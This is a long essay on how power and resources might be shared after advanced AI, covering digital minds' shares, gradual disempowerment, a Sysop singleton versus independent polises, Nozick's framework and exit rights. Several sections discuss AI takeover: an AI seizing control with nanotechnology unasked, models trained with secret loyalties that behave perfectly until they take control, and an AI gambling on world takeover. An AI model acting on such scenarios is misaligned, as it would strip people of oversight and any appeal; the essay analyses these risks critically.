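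Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. For a utilitarian, this is 99.99 per cent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. They think it might be over 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything, because the total would be so much larger than today's. The second figure depends on how quickly people's wants level off as they get more. By the estimates Restrepo cites, computing could still grow by 33 tenfold steps. If each tenfold increase in resources is worth as much to people as the one before, people who keep only a ten-thousandth lose four of those steps, or about 12 per cent of the gain. That is close to Shulman and Bostrom's figure, and people would lose even less if their wants level off sooner. The compromise would not satisfy someone who wants to fill galaxies with her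 own descendants.

They test limits on reproduction by asking whether people would accept the same limits for themselves. If humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, legislators would probably ration permits or require parents to post a bond for each child's needs, and might also make people who copied themselves share one vote with their copies. Yudkowsky's allotment works like a bond that the child keeps. Sharing votes would prevent people from winning elections by making copies, but a copy with a millionth of a vote might reasonably object that she never agreed to it.

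Digital minds would also have to keep to the bargain after they outnumbered humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest designing most new minds to want to uphold it. They admit that people would object to engineering children this way, but point out that a digital mind has no natural default preferences, so its programmer has to give it some.

### Why anyone would grant the shares

Yudkowsky's scheme needs a Friendly AI powerful enough to hand out the Solar System regardless of what governments and owners think. If AI arrives more slowly, under the control of many states and companies, they will have to agree to share. Workers are in a strong position now because production depends on them. Korinek writes output in the industrial age as F(K, L), where K is capital and L is labour. During that age, machines multiplied much faster than workers, and wages in advanced countries rose about 20-fold. With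 AI and robots that can do any job, output becomes F(K, L + M), where M stands for the machines. As in Restrepo's model, human work is then worth only as much as the machines needed to replace it, and factories can always make more machines.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that if AI replaces workers, people will lose influence over economies, states and cultures as well as wages. These systems now serve human wants fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people in order to function. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending and workers receive about 60 per cent of income. With less income from work, people would have less money to steer the economy with, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to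 its citizens. These losses would reinforce each other, because companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner intended, because firms that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that relied on AI.

They describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich through investments or government payments while their share of economic power falls towards zero. In the more severe outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Someone who wants only a house, a garden and a good doctor might see the milder outcome as a success. She would have more real freedom than she does today, but no way to defend it.

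Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI with oil. Governments that live on oil revenue don't need educated, productive taxpayers, and many neglect their people. Drago and Laine expect governments that live on AI revenue to behave similarly, and to worry that paying a basic income would put them behind rival states. But they don't think this is inevitable. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a person, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child deaths from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while Equatorial Guinea cut them only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who made this comparison, attribute such generosity to rulers' fear of revolt. Norway, which was already a stable democracy with honest officials when oil was found there, did better than either.

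These cases show that incentives alone do not determine the outcome, but the reasons for the exceptions are only partly reassuring. Drago and Laine point out that a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would have little to fear from a revolt. Norway's example would mainly help countries that already have good institutions.

States support millions of pensioners who no longer work. But pensioners vote, most of them paid contributions for decades, and their children still do work that the state needs, so it is hard to know how much of this support would remain if states needed nobody's work.

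A better reply is that supporting people would come to take only a tiny share of output. Suppose that two states reinvest everything they do not give to their citizens, and that their growth is proportional to what they reinvest. If one gives nothing and the other gives 0.01 per cent of its output, the generous state will be only about 0.14 per cent poorer by the time its rival has grown a millionfold. If it gives 30 per cent throughout, it will have grown only about 16,000-fold by then. The dangerous period is therefore the transition, when support still takes a large share of output and generosity would leave a state far behind its rivals. Later, generosity would hardly slow its growth. Drago and Laine answer that greed and competition have no natural stopping point. That is true, but a ruler who withheld even a ten-thousandth of his wealth from his people would have to be indifferent or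 hostile to them, not merely greedy.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. People who saw this happening might interrupt it while they could still vote and strike. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would manage this, because the same companies would be shaping what they read and whom they elect. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody, including themselves, has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

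### Income, capital or computing power

Current proposals for sharing the gains differ mainly in what each person would hold.

| Proposal | What each person holds | Main weakness | If people copy themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | A regular payment | Whoever pays can stop paying | Each new claimant shrinks the payment |
| Shares in AI capital | Part-ownership of companies or a fund | Owners may sell cheaply, or lose control to managers | Copiers divide their own holdings |
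| Guaranteed computing power | A quantity or fraction of computing | Hard to use without good AI, energy and network access | Depends on whether each copy gets a new guarantee |

A basic income is the easiest to understand and the quickest to introduce, because many states already know how to pay benefits. Experiments with cash transfers can show what people do with the money, but not whether a government that no longer needed its people would keep paying. Drago and Laine also note that it would be awkward for the payments to depend on taxes from AI companies, which would by then be the government's most important supporters.

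Owning capital gives people a claim that does not depend on each year's government budget. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed in 2021 that large American companies should give shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value each year to a fund for all adult citizens. A 2025 United States law applies the principle of giving people capital by putting $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, but that is too little to free anyone from work. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. If it paid out 3 per cent a year, each person would get about $9,000, though in practice the government spends the money on their behalf.

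People can also lose their ownership. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, many sold them cheaply, and a few buyers became very rich. Forbidding sales would prevent this, but it would also stop people from using their capital to build a town together. A reasonable compromise would let people spend the income from their capital freely but not sell the last part of it. This is close to a Minimum Living Space for people who already exist.

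Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might instead get a slice of a future AI model's computing power, to use, sell or give away. His company would be selling that computing power, so he has an interest in the idea. Its advantage is that a person with her own capable AI could design a house or contest a court ruling without asking anyone for money. Drago and Laine similarly want AI that answers to individual users, because they think people should keep some economic power and not live on charity. But once an AI does all the work, its user contributes only her ownership of it, so giving people AI is another way of giving them capital.

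The guarantee would also have to be a fraction of all computing power. If computing keeps getting cheaper, a fixed number of operations that seemed generous in one decade might be worth almost nothing in the next. A fixed fraction would keep pace with growth, provided that anyone who created a new person gave that person a fraction out of their own. If each copy could instead claim an equal fraction from the common stock, everyone's fraction would shrink with every copy, and people would again gain by copying themselves before others did.

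## Who would enforce the rules between societies

A share of the Solar System is worth little if a neighbour can take it, and a Minimum Living Space doesn't help a new citizen whose creator refuses to hand it over. Either each society has to protect itself, or a central enforcer (a single authority, human or AI) has to protect them all by upholding the few rules every society must keep. Yudkowsky compared the two arrangements in 2001 and leaned towards the central enforcer.

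### Independent polises

Yudkowsky used Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* as an example of societies that protect themselves. Almost everyone in it has uploaded and lives in a polis, a self-governing community of minds that run on computers. Yudkowsky guessed that one polis might be a few metres across and hold trillions of citizens or more, though Egan gives no figure. A few minds move around the Solar System in robot bodies, and even fewer people remain biological, on Earth. Each polis has its own operating system. The polises belong to a Coalition, but no authority runs them all.

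A mistake in one polis's rules would not affect the others. Yudkowsky complained that Egan never explains why the polises are all at peace. Being free, immortal and rich might make most people peaceful, but one aggressor is enough to start a war. The outcome would depend on whether attack or defence is stronger once technology reaches its limits. He thought either was possible, and he saw a serious problem in both cases.

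### If attack is stronger

Suppose every new superintelligence becomes the operating system of a polis, so that each group can live under its own definition of Friendliness. Most of these AIs are good, and a few are bad but keep to themselves. Sooner or later one is an aggressor, and it takes over everyone not already behind defences it can't break. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up.

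He gave no probabilities, but an example shows how the argument works. If each new polis has a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance that the first n include no aggressor is 0.99ⁿ. That is 37 per cent after 100 polises and 0.7 per cent after 500, and it keeps falling towards zero. The calculation assumes that the chances are independent and stay at 1 per cent. The table relaxes each assumption in turn.

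| Chance that a new polis is an aggressor | No aggressor among 100 | No aggressor among 500 | No aggressor ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1%, independently | 37% | 0.7% | 0% |
| All share one design, equally likely to mean 0% or 2% for each | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% for the first hundred, then half as much for each further hundred | 37% | 14% | 13% |

In the second row, all the founders use the same design, and nobody knows whether it is sound. The average chance that a polis turns aggressive is still 1 per cent, but there is a 50 per cent chance that nothing ever goes wrong. In the third row, the founders learn from experience, or existing polises inspect new ones. The expected number of aggressors then never exceeds two, however many polises there are. So Yudkowsky was wrong if he thought an aggressor was inevitable, but a 50 per cent or 13 per cent chance of lasting peace is not much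 comfort. A shared design could also be more dangerous than the table suggests, if a flaw in it makes many polises turn aggressive at once.

To support his view that attack is strong, he pointed out that no present-day shield would survive a direct nuclear hit. But states with nuclear weapons have mostly avoided fighting each other directly, because the victim could hit back. Polises might deter each other too, especially if they hid backup copies of their citizens and weapons. Deterrence would fail against an aggressor that could find all the copies or did not care whether it survived.

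### If defence is stronger

If no polis can break into another, each is safe from attack by its neighbours, but nobody can rescue the victims of a polis whose rulers create minds in order to torture them. Yudkowsky called this a "hell polis" and thought it a worse problem than war. If a hell polis ran a trillion victims at a thousand times human speed, they would live through 10¹⁵ years of torment in one calendar year, hundreds of times the combined length of every human life so far.

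Yudkowsky's two cases leave out the technologies in between. Suppose breaking into a polis takes ten times its strength. Among a hundred equally strong polises, no single polis could conquer another, but ninety-nine together could break into a hell polis and free its victims. Independent polises would then avoid both of the problems he raises.

Joint enforcement by the polises would work only while they stayed roughly equal in power, and an ambitious one might spend a century quietly outgrowing the rest. The others would also have to find out what was happening inside a sealed computer and agree to contribute to a rescue that each would prefer to leave to somebody else. If ninety-nine polises can break into a hell polis, they can also break into any other polis they dislike, so a small one with an unpopular religion would have reason to worry.

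### How a Sysop would act

These two problems were Yudkowsky's reason for expecting the Sysop Scenario, in which a single Friendly AI, the Sysop, runs underneath every community. On an ordinary computer, the operating system refuses a program's request to write over another program's memory. The Sysop would control matter in much the same way. In Yudkowsky's example, a man can do anything he wants with the mass he controls until he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at your house. He then gets an "illegal operation" error and the laser never works, so no police or courts are involved. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he used it to make the point that an all-powerful machine need not meddle.

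Communities could still set their own rules, as polises do, through what he called "Sysop skins" on top of the underlying system. The Sysop would step in if a community's rulers tried to create a mind and abuse it. It would also stay on Earth, out of sight, even if only people who had refused the new technology lived there. Its job would be to stop anyone from launching a hell polis, absorbing the other inhabitants or using a home computer to create an AI they could torment.

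The home computer is a harder case than the laser. To protect a mind inside one, the Sysop would have to know what every computer was running and which programs could suffer. People would have no privacy from the Sysop, even if they never noticed it. It would also have to settle disputes in which the harm is less obvious, such as when somebody builds a huge mirror on his own property that puts a neighbour's farm in permanent shade. An operating system has an easier job, because it keeps a record of which program each piece of memory belongs to.

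In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI would first develop nanotechnology, then make itself the Sysop, and then sweep the Earth with microscopic machines. After that, it would ask people whether they wanted to upload or stay, but nobody would ask them whether they wanted a Sysop.

He favoured the Sysop because of the two problems with independent polises, not as a moral axiom, and said he would lose that reason if someone showed that the polises had neither problem or that a Sysop would not help. He listed several objections that could change his conclusion, including that no single entity can be trusted with power and that imposing any one underlying moral rule on everybody is unacceptable. He called all of these factual claims, so a Friendly AI could check them. That is right about trust, since an AI could study how often power corrupts and whom. But evidence about results will not settle the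 matter for someone who thinks it wrong to impose a single rule on everybody, because she is not making a prediction.

### All the eggs in one basket

A Sysop would be a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxes and who gets which land. The main danger Bostrom sees is that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation, with no other states to limit the damage. When there are many states, a bad one does less damage because others may overtake or invade it, some of its people may leave, and reformers can point to better-run neighbours.

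Suppose that a Sysop has a 10 per cent chance of turning out bad, and that each of a hundred equally large polises does too. On average, the same number of people end up under bad rule either way. With the Sysop, either everyone is fine or nobody is. With independent polises, about ten will go bad, and people in the other ninety or so can try again with what they have learned. That is a good reason to prefer the polises if defence is stronger than attack. If attack is stronger, the bad polises might conquer the rest, and the Sysop looks safer.

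Yudkowsky thought a Sysop less likely to go bad than a human ruler. He argued that people tend to abuse power because ancestors who abused it had more descendants, and that a designed mind would have no such history. His whole case for letting an AI take great power depended on the claim that only humans are corruptible in this way. An AI may well lack the hunger for status that corrupts politicians, but it could still be bad because its builders gave it a bad goal. Today's AI systems also inherit some human tendencies from the human writing they learn from. In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin (2026), MacAskill said that these systems are already somewhat averse to risk because people are. They might inherit a taste for power in the same way.

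### No appeal

Even a Sysop that never made a mistake would leave people with nobody to appeal to. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, bases this objection on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. For Pettit, someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices without having to take account of your interests as you see them, even if they never interfere. A dog whose kind owner lets it roam the house is free only while the owner allows it. Democratic governments interfere with people constantly, but citizens can contest their decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow them. People could argue with a superintelligence, and it might listen, but they could not remove it.

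Pettit also uses an "eyeball test" of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects that people would instead try to please the AI, as dogs and cats try to please their owners. He concludes that anyone who thinks superintelligence is a real prospect has strong reason to want a halt to research that might lead to it.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, answers that by the same reasoning people should hope that God does not exist, since nobody could contest or overthrow God either. Anyone who would welcome a good God therefore has to reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck suggests rejecting the one that says people should want complete freedom. He imagines a decadent humanity that decides to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten its luxuries. Luck thinks it would be better to have an AI that can act against human interests,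 even though it dominates people, because it would prevent the slaughter and an AI without that ability would not. He wants people to be "optimally free", which means having as much freedom as possible while such an AI can still step in when that is right.

The example shows that the benefits of domination can outweigh its harms, but not that a real Sysop would step in only when it should. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator. But Sparrow's standard also counts against independent polises, because many people would have worse masters without the Sysop. If attack is stronger than defence, the citizens of a small polis live at the mercy of every larger one. If defence is stronger, the victims in a hell polis have a master whom no outsider can stop.

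Builders could try to design in a means of appeal, such as a rule that the Sysop must stand down if nine tenths of all citizens vote to remove it. But the Sysop would still count the votes and decide whether a person's thousand copies share one vote or get one each.

### Rules that nobody can break

Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance and control over people's minds might last forever, and its first rules might last as long. If legislators had built a Sysop in 1800 to protect property as the law then defined it, it would have stopped an enslaved woman in Virginia from running away and anyone else from hiding her. Reformers have often relied on people breaking bad laws, which a Sysop that prevents offences would make impossible.

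Yudkowsky saw part of this danger and wanted an AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. Such an AI might have freed the woman in Virginia against its builders' wishes. But the AI would then decide when the rules should change, and people who disagreed would again have no appeal. A simpler precaution would be to let rules expire. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists "explicitly temporary commitments" as one way of keeping options open. A rule that lapses after thirty years unless people renew it gives them a regular chance to notice a mistake. But it could also expire just when they need it, and few people would want to put the rule against hell polises to a vote every thirty years.

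### Who builds it

The people who build a central enforcer might build it to serve themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could let a very small group seize a country. Plotters have always needed help from many people, some of whom may refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, a KGB special forces unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within days. Plotters with AIs that could do the work of soldiers and officials would not need anyone's agreement.

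Davidson and his colleagues describe several ways a coup could happen. A head of state could openly order AIs that are loyal only to him. A company's engineers could train a secret loyalty into a model, which might then pass it on to the models it helps to build. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan the coup. These dangers are greater for a Sysop than for an ordinary army, because the plotters would need to succeed only once, after which the Sysop would treat any attempt to undo the coup as an illegal operation. Testers might not discover a secret loyalty in time, since an AI could behave perfectly until it had taken control. Yudkowsky's hope that a Friendly AI would correct its programmers' mistakes is no protection, because these programmers would not have made it Friendly.

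Several parties could check each other's work instead. Davidson and his colleagues want companies and governments to forbid their AIs from helping with a coup, let outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most capable systems. Each precaution depends on someone outside the project having enough power to insist on it.

### A coalition of democracies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers how a world government could arise without anyone planning a takeover. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. If AI then improves itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could get so far ahead of everyone else that it becomes a de facto world government. The paper tentatively concludes that this possibility makes it more desirable for a coalition of democratic governments to run the project.

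In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill explained why several countries would be safer than one. Any single democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian while it develops superintelligence, but five are unlikely to all do so. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance, the chance that all five do is 0.03 per cent. The chance that at least three do, and can outvote the others, is about 6 per cent, still well below 20. As with the polises, though, the calculation assumes that the risks are independent. The same technology would tempt all five leaders in the same years, and a movement that won power in one country could win it in others.

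MacAskill thinks the countries would influence each other for the better. When writing the AI's constitution together, each would want the AI to refuse to help the others' leaders seize power. He also doubts that any single ruler would use supreme power well. He cites Stalin, Hitler and Mao as evidence that the people who get total power are not a random sample. He also argues that someone with total power is less likely to reflect well on their values, because that kind of reflection tends to come from dealing with other people.

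Wiblin objected that MacAskill, who fears concentrated power, was describing a project that might have to get rid of all its competitors. MacAskill agreed that there was "a huge tension". He defended the coalition mainly as better than a project run by the United States alone, which he thinks is the likely alternative. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the best version he could find, but he warns in the note that it is unfinished and that he does not plan to pursue it further.

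A coalition would also leave out most countries. Forethought's *Article Series* recommends that the coalition's governing arrangements be explicitly interim, and that countries outside it receive major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. It is hard to see how these reassurances could be credible if only the coalition had superintelligence. Countries outside would be in the position of Sparrow's pet, though the coalition's members might restrain one another.

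### Agreements from which everyone gains

Rivals might also agree not to fight because they have so much to gain from peace. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Drexler (2018) asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. He argued that fighting over them would look silly because cooperation would be a safer way to become much better off. In an essay with the same title, Drexler (2024) calls an outcome "Paretotopian" if almost everyone is better off than now and almost nobody is worse off. People's view of their interests depends on the options they think they have, so a much better option could change that view, though Drexler does not claim that conflicts of interest would disappear.

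Suppose that two equal rivals expect resources to grow a thousandfold. If they share, each ends up with 1,000 times what it has now. If they fight, the winner gets 2,000 times as much and the loser keeps what it has. They may value each doubling about as much as the one before. Sharing is then worth about ten doublings and winning about eleven, so a rival should fight only if its chance of winning is above 91 per cent. But if it values resources in direct proportion to their amount, for example because it wants to fill the galaxy with its own descendants, it should fight whenever its chance is above 50 per cent.

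MacAskill makes the same point about AIs. He told Wiblin that rebellions are rare in rich democracies partly because people there have a lot to lose. He wants developers to train AIs to prefer a safe, modest gain to a gamble on taking over the world. An AI without this preference would be very expensive to buy off. If it had an even chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars, people would have to offer it $500 trillion.

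Whichever party to an agreement pulled ahead could break its promise to share, so the others would want a guarantee before they disarmed. The parties could jointly build an AI whose overriding goal was to enforce the treaty, and each could inspect the design. This AI would be a central enforcer with a narrower job than the Sysop and more than one builder, which seems safer than one that a single group had built in secret. But it might never deal with hell polises. The victims would not yet exist when the parties signed, so nobody would be bargaining for them, and "better off than now" has no clear meaning for a mind that does not exist now.

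Bostrom describes an even looser arrangement that he still counts as a singleton, in which followers of a moral code favour one another until joining is in everybody's interest. Polises could, for example, trade only with polises that accept inspection. This might work well on a polis that needed its neighbours, but a hell polis with its own energy supply could do without trade. More broadly, Bostrom argues that a singleton need not be a tyranny, or even noticeable. A democratic world republic would be one, and a good singleton might deliberately keep many different societies within it so that people could still compare them. He also lists problems that may have no solution without a singleton, citing the economist Robin Hanson's model in which colonists racing to claim space burn up the resources they set out to claim.

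### The Culture

Iain M. Banks wrote a series of novels about a society called the Culture, which has abundance, no money and no written laws. Its roughly thirty trillion citizens live mostly on ships and in huge artificial habitats. Minds, AIs far more intelligent than any human, run nearly everything. They could read people's thoughts, but this is taboo, and they shun any Mind that does it. A murderer gets a "slap-drone", a robot that follows him around to make sure he doesn't kill again. This is less intrusive than a Sysop, but it doesn't prevent the first murder.

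The citizens can do almost anything they like, including leave. When they voted to go to war with a rival civilisation, those who objected broke away and formed their own society. They are freer than anyone alive today by most people's standards, but not free at all by Pettit's, because the Minds could overrule them and they could not prevent it. Some characters in the novels call the humans pets, and others suspect that the Minds steer the votes.

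People who disagree about the Culture mostly disagree about why freedom matters. Its citizens lose very little if freedom matters because it lets them live as they want, but they have lost something important if it also matters that nobody should be their master, however kind the Minds are. The first view seems closer to what most people would choose if the alternative were a dangerous or much poorer life. But readers can be sure the Minds are kind because Banks wrote them that way, and people deciding whether to hand power to a real AI would not have that assurance.

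The Culture also has no authority over its neighbours, and in *Surface Detail* some of them run virtual Hells, in which they torture the minds of their dead. The civilisations for and against the Hells agree to settle the matter with a simulated war. The Culture hates the Hells but officially stays out of the war. A Sysop would have prevented the Hells from running.

In exchange, the Culture's citizens have some protection that a single Sysop could not give them. The many Minds watch and judge one another, and a citizen who fell out with one could ask another for help.

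## Many societies side by side, with the right to leave

Once somebody keeps the peace between societies, people can sort themselves into communities that suit them. Nozick (1974) did not believe that one society could be best for everyone, and asked readers to imagine Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra, Picasso and Moses all living in any one utopia they had seen described in detail. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he proposed a framework for such sorting, in which anyone may found a community, nobody has to join it, and its members may leave.

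### Imagined worlds

Nozick starts with a thought experiment in which you create a world and its people by imagining them. Those people have the same power as you. Any of them may leave for a world they imagine, whose inhabitants may leave in turn, and you may abandon your own world if you no longer like it without them. The process stops only if people reach stable worlds. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another that they would prefer and believe would last under the same rules.

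The condition that an imagined world must last rules out many daydreams. A man might prefer a world in which he was king and everybody else worked for him, but his subjects would leave and form the same world without him. His daydream therefore doesn't make the world he lives in unstable.

Nozick doesn't let you imagine people who you know will want above all to live in your world. Otherwise you could create slaves who loved their slavery, and they would never choose to leave for another world. Even with this rule, a stable world may be horrible by anyone else's standards because, as Nozick admits, all its inhabitants might accept an atrocious principle.

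### What each member can ask for

Suppose four villagers get 40 units of benefit, or 10 each. A doctor would raise the total to 60, so her presence adds 20. If she demands 25, the others keep only 35 and would do better without her. If they offer her 12, they keep 48, but an identical village could offer her 15 and still gain 5. The villages outbid each other until she gets nearly 20. They can't agree to hold her share down, because she can always imagine another village. Nozick concluded that each member of a stable association receives what their presence adds, which economists call a marginal contribution.

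He offered this as an intuitive argument, and it can't hold for everyone in every case. In his own example, a community of n people produces n² units and shares them equally. Ten people produce 100, so each gets 10. An eleventh would raise everyone's share to 11, so people keep leaving for larger communities and no size is stable. The example also raises a problem for the rule about contributions. Nine people produce 81, so each of the ten can claim to add 19. Giving each of them 19 would take 190 units, but the community produces only 100.

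Nozick thought stability was more likely once he allowed that a person can gain more from membership than the other members give up. A man who loves living among musicians, for example, gains much from them, and they give up nothing. Stable communities would therefore tend to contain people with different talents who enjoy one another. Their members could also agree unanimously on another principle, such as an equal share for anyone who joins, since people who disliked it would go elsewhere.

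If machines did all the work, hardly anyone would add much to what a community produced. People would mostly contribute their company, and a village might compete for a good storyteller as it once did for a doctor. A disagreeable man could find that nobody wanted him. He would have the right to leave his community but nowhere to go, unless another community admitted everyone on principle.

### Where the real world differs

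Nozick lists four differences between real communities and imagined ones. Cheap land, cheap travel and a Friendly AI would reduce all four, but not eliminate them.

| In the real world | What abundance and AI would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot create the companions they want | AI could find like-minded people anywhere, or make new minds | Minds made to like a community have not chosen it |
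| Communities get in each other's way | More land, or virtual worlds, would give them more room | Attacks and disputes, which need an enforcer |
| Learning about other communities and moving to them is costly | Both would be nearly free | Leaving friends and family |
| Some communities keep members ignorant of the alternatives | AI could tell everyone what else exists | Rulers could use AI to control what members learn |

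Creating companions would break Nozick's rule against cheating. A founder short of members could make a thousand digital minds who loved life in his town, and they would be in the same position as the slaves who love their slavery.

Nozick also warned that meeting more of the model's conditions does not always improve matters while others remain unmet. If moving became free but rulers could still control information, the rulers most afraid of losing members would have more reason to keep them ignorant.

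A real community can also be stable for bad reasons. Bader's *The framework for utopia* lists several. Members may stay because moving is too expensive, because someone forces them, because they wrongly think a better community would collapse, or because each would move only if the others did. AI could help with the last of these by asking a thousand people in confidence whether they would go if the other 999 went too. But rulers could make a community stable by brainwashing or killing everyone who was dissatisfied, and Nozick's definition of a stable association would not rule this out. His theory of rights would, but he wanted his argument about utopia not to depend on it. So outsiders can't tell that a community is good just because nobody wants to leave.

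Nozick had a separate argument for people who believe that one kind of society is best for everyone. He thought nobody knows enough to design that society in advance, so people should try many communities, abandon the bad ones and copy the good ones. He insisted that people must live in these communities, not just simulate them on a computer. A superintelligence weakens this argument because it might predict quite well how a proposed community would turn out. But a simulation detailed enough to show how people would feel after thirty years might contain people who actually had those feelings and had never agreed to take part.

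### Archipelago and the sectors

The blogger Scott Alexander described a similar arrangement in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), with more detail about the rules. He thought it wasn't enough to leave individuals alone, because their surroundings affect what they choose. While he was on a diet, his colleagues kept leaving doughnuts in the doctors' lounge, and he kept eating them. But if a society may ban anything that does indirect harm, each group will try to ban what the others like. His solution was to let people who want the same surroundings live together.

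He imagines a wizard who reveals an uncharted archipelago and gives a free ship to any group big enough to start a colony. Each colony writes a charter, which may set up anything from a direct democracy to an absolute monarchy. A central government called UniGov keeps a few rules:

- No community may invade another, and a joint army stops any that tries.
- No community may do serious damage to others, for example through its carbon emissions.
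- No community may send another films, broadcasts or goods that it wants to keep out.
- Anyone may leave at any time, with a free ticket from the nearest UniGov embassy.
- Every child must take a class about the other communities and how to reach them.
- People who use a community's expensive services and then move to avoid its taxes may have to keep paying.

UniGov also runs a capital that admits anyone, which solves the disagreeable man's problem. Abundance would make the rule about taxes much less important, since AI teachers and doctors would cost very little.

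Alexander jokes that if a community tries to stop a girl from reaching an embassy, UniGov will burn its city and salt its fields. A real enforcer would need a milder penalty, because burning the city would harm the other children living there.

Founding communities is easier on empty islands than where people already live. Someone in the LessWrong discussion of *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star* remarked that the United States would become more like Archipelago if California or Texas seceded. But millions of Californians and Texans might not want to secede. Nozick saw a similar difficulty in communities that change. He thought "don't join" was a fair answer to someone who dislikes a community's rules, but "leave" was a harsher one to someone who has spent most of her life there. He suggested that people make contracts when they join, requiring the community to compensate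 them if it changed too much, and they could use the money to move.

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a scenario he calls "benevolent dictator", in which an AI is in charge. The AI divides the Earth into sectors for different ways of life, such as the pursuit of knowledge, religious devotion or pleasure. It forbids people in every sector to harm others, make weapons, evade surveillance or build a rival superintelligence, and each sector adds its own laws. If two women fall in love in a sector that punishes this with prison, the AI lets them choose between prison and leaving for good. They have a right to leave, but they may never see their old friends again if they do. Tegmark still expects many people to be dissatisfied. Some would want more children than the AI allows, and others would resent having no say in what humanity does as a whole.

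People in Tegmark's scenario can spend a week in one sector and the weekend in another. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) imagine even looser membership, with people assembling a worldview from separate parts and joining temporary coalitions, much as programmers join open-source projects. They argue that abundance would make this possible because nobody would need a group to survive. A woman could then pray with one set of people and farm with another. But they also want worldviews to stay open to one another, which would not suit a monastery whose members want to share their whole lives and keep the rest of the world out.

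### Is the right to leave enough?

A right of exit is the right to leave a community, together with the means to do so. The political philosopher Chandran Kukathas, who wrote *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), thinks a weaker right is nearly enough. He would let a community run its affairs as illiberally as it likes, as long as nobody forces members to stay and a wider society will take them in. In his view, a woman is free to leave even if she would lose her home and her family by going.

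Kukathas accepts that some communities would leave children unschooled, arrange their marriages or refuse them ordinary medical care. He thinks the alternative is worse, because an authority with the power to correct every injustice would have to impose its own idea of justice on people who disagree with it, and that idea might be wrong.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002) that the people with most reason to leave are often the least able to. She was thinking of girls in patriarchal communities, whose parents may take them out of school early and marry them young. As a result, they can't earn a living and soon have children they would have to leave behind. They may also grow up believing that a good woman obeys, and never seriously consider leaving. Someone who can't credibly threaten to leave has less influence over how the others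 treat her. Many women also want to keep their religion and their families but be treated better within them, and moving to another community would not achieve that.

Abundance would remove the material obstacles to leaving a society. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada denied former members of a Hutterite colony any share of the property they had helped to build. Hutterites are Christians who hold property in common, and the colony had expelled these members after they joined another church. With a Minimum Living Space that they could not sign away, each of them would at least have had somewhere to live.

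But a house and an income do not help a woman who has never thought of leaving. This part of Okin's objection applies as strongly in a rich society as in a poor one, and possibly more so, because a community's own AI teachers could answer every question a child asks in the way its elders preferred.

Adults can also give up their right to leave. Nozick thought that someone might owe her community something if it had paid for her education on the understanding that she would stay, and he believed a free system would even let people sell themselves into slavery. Bader points out that this conflicts with the argument about utopia, because a person held to an old promise is no longer living where she wants to. An end to ageing would make the conflict worse, because a promise made at twenty might still bind someone at two thousand, when she would have little in common with the person who made it.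 A time limit on such promises seems sensible, and communities would lose little from one if training a replacement cost almost nothing.

### Children

Kukathas's argument is most convincing for adults who chose their community, and children have not chosen theirs. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court sided with three Amish parents who had refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to school after the eighth grade. The Amish are Christians who live mainly by farming and crafts and avoid much modern technology. State law required school until 16, and a local court had fined each parent five dollars. The Supreme Court held that another year or two of school would do little to prepare the children for Amish life and would endanger the community's religion.

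Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because nobody had asked most of the children what they wanted. Only one of them, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she objected to high school on religious grounds. Douglas wrote that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and that her parents' decision could permanently prevent it.

According to the Young Center at Elizabethtown College, which studies the Amish, about 85 per cent or more of Amish young people join the church. They decide as young adults, often after a few years of seeing more of the outside world. Those who leave before baptism can usually stay in touch with their families, but the church shuns people who leave afterwards.

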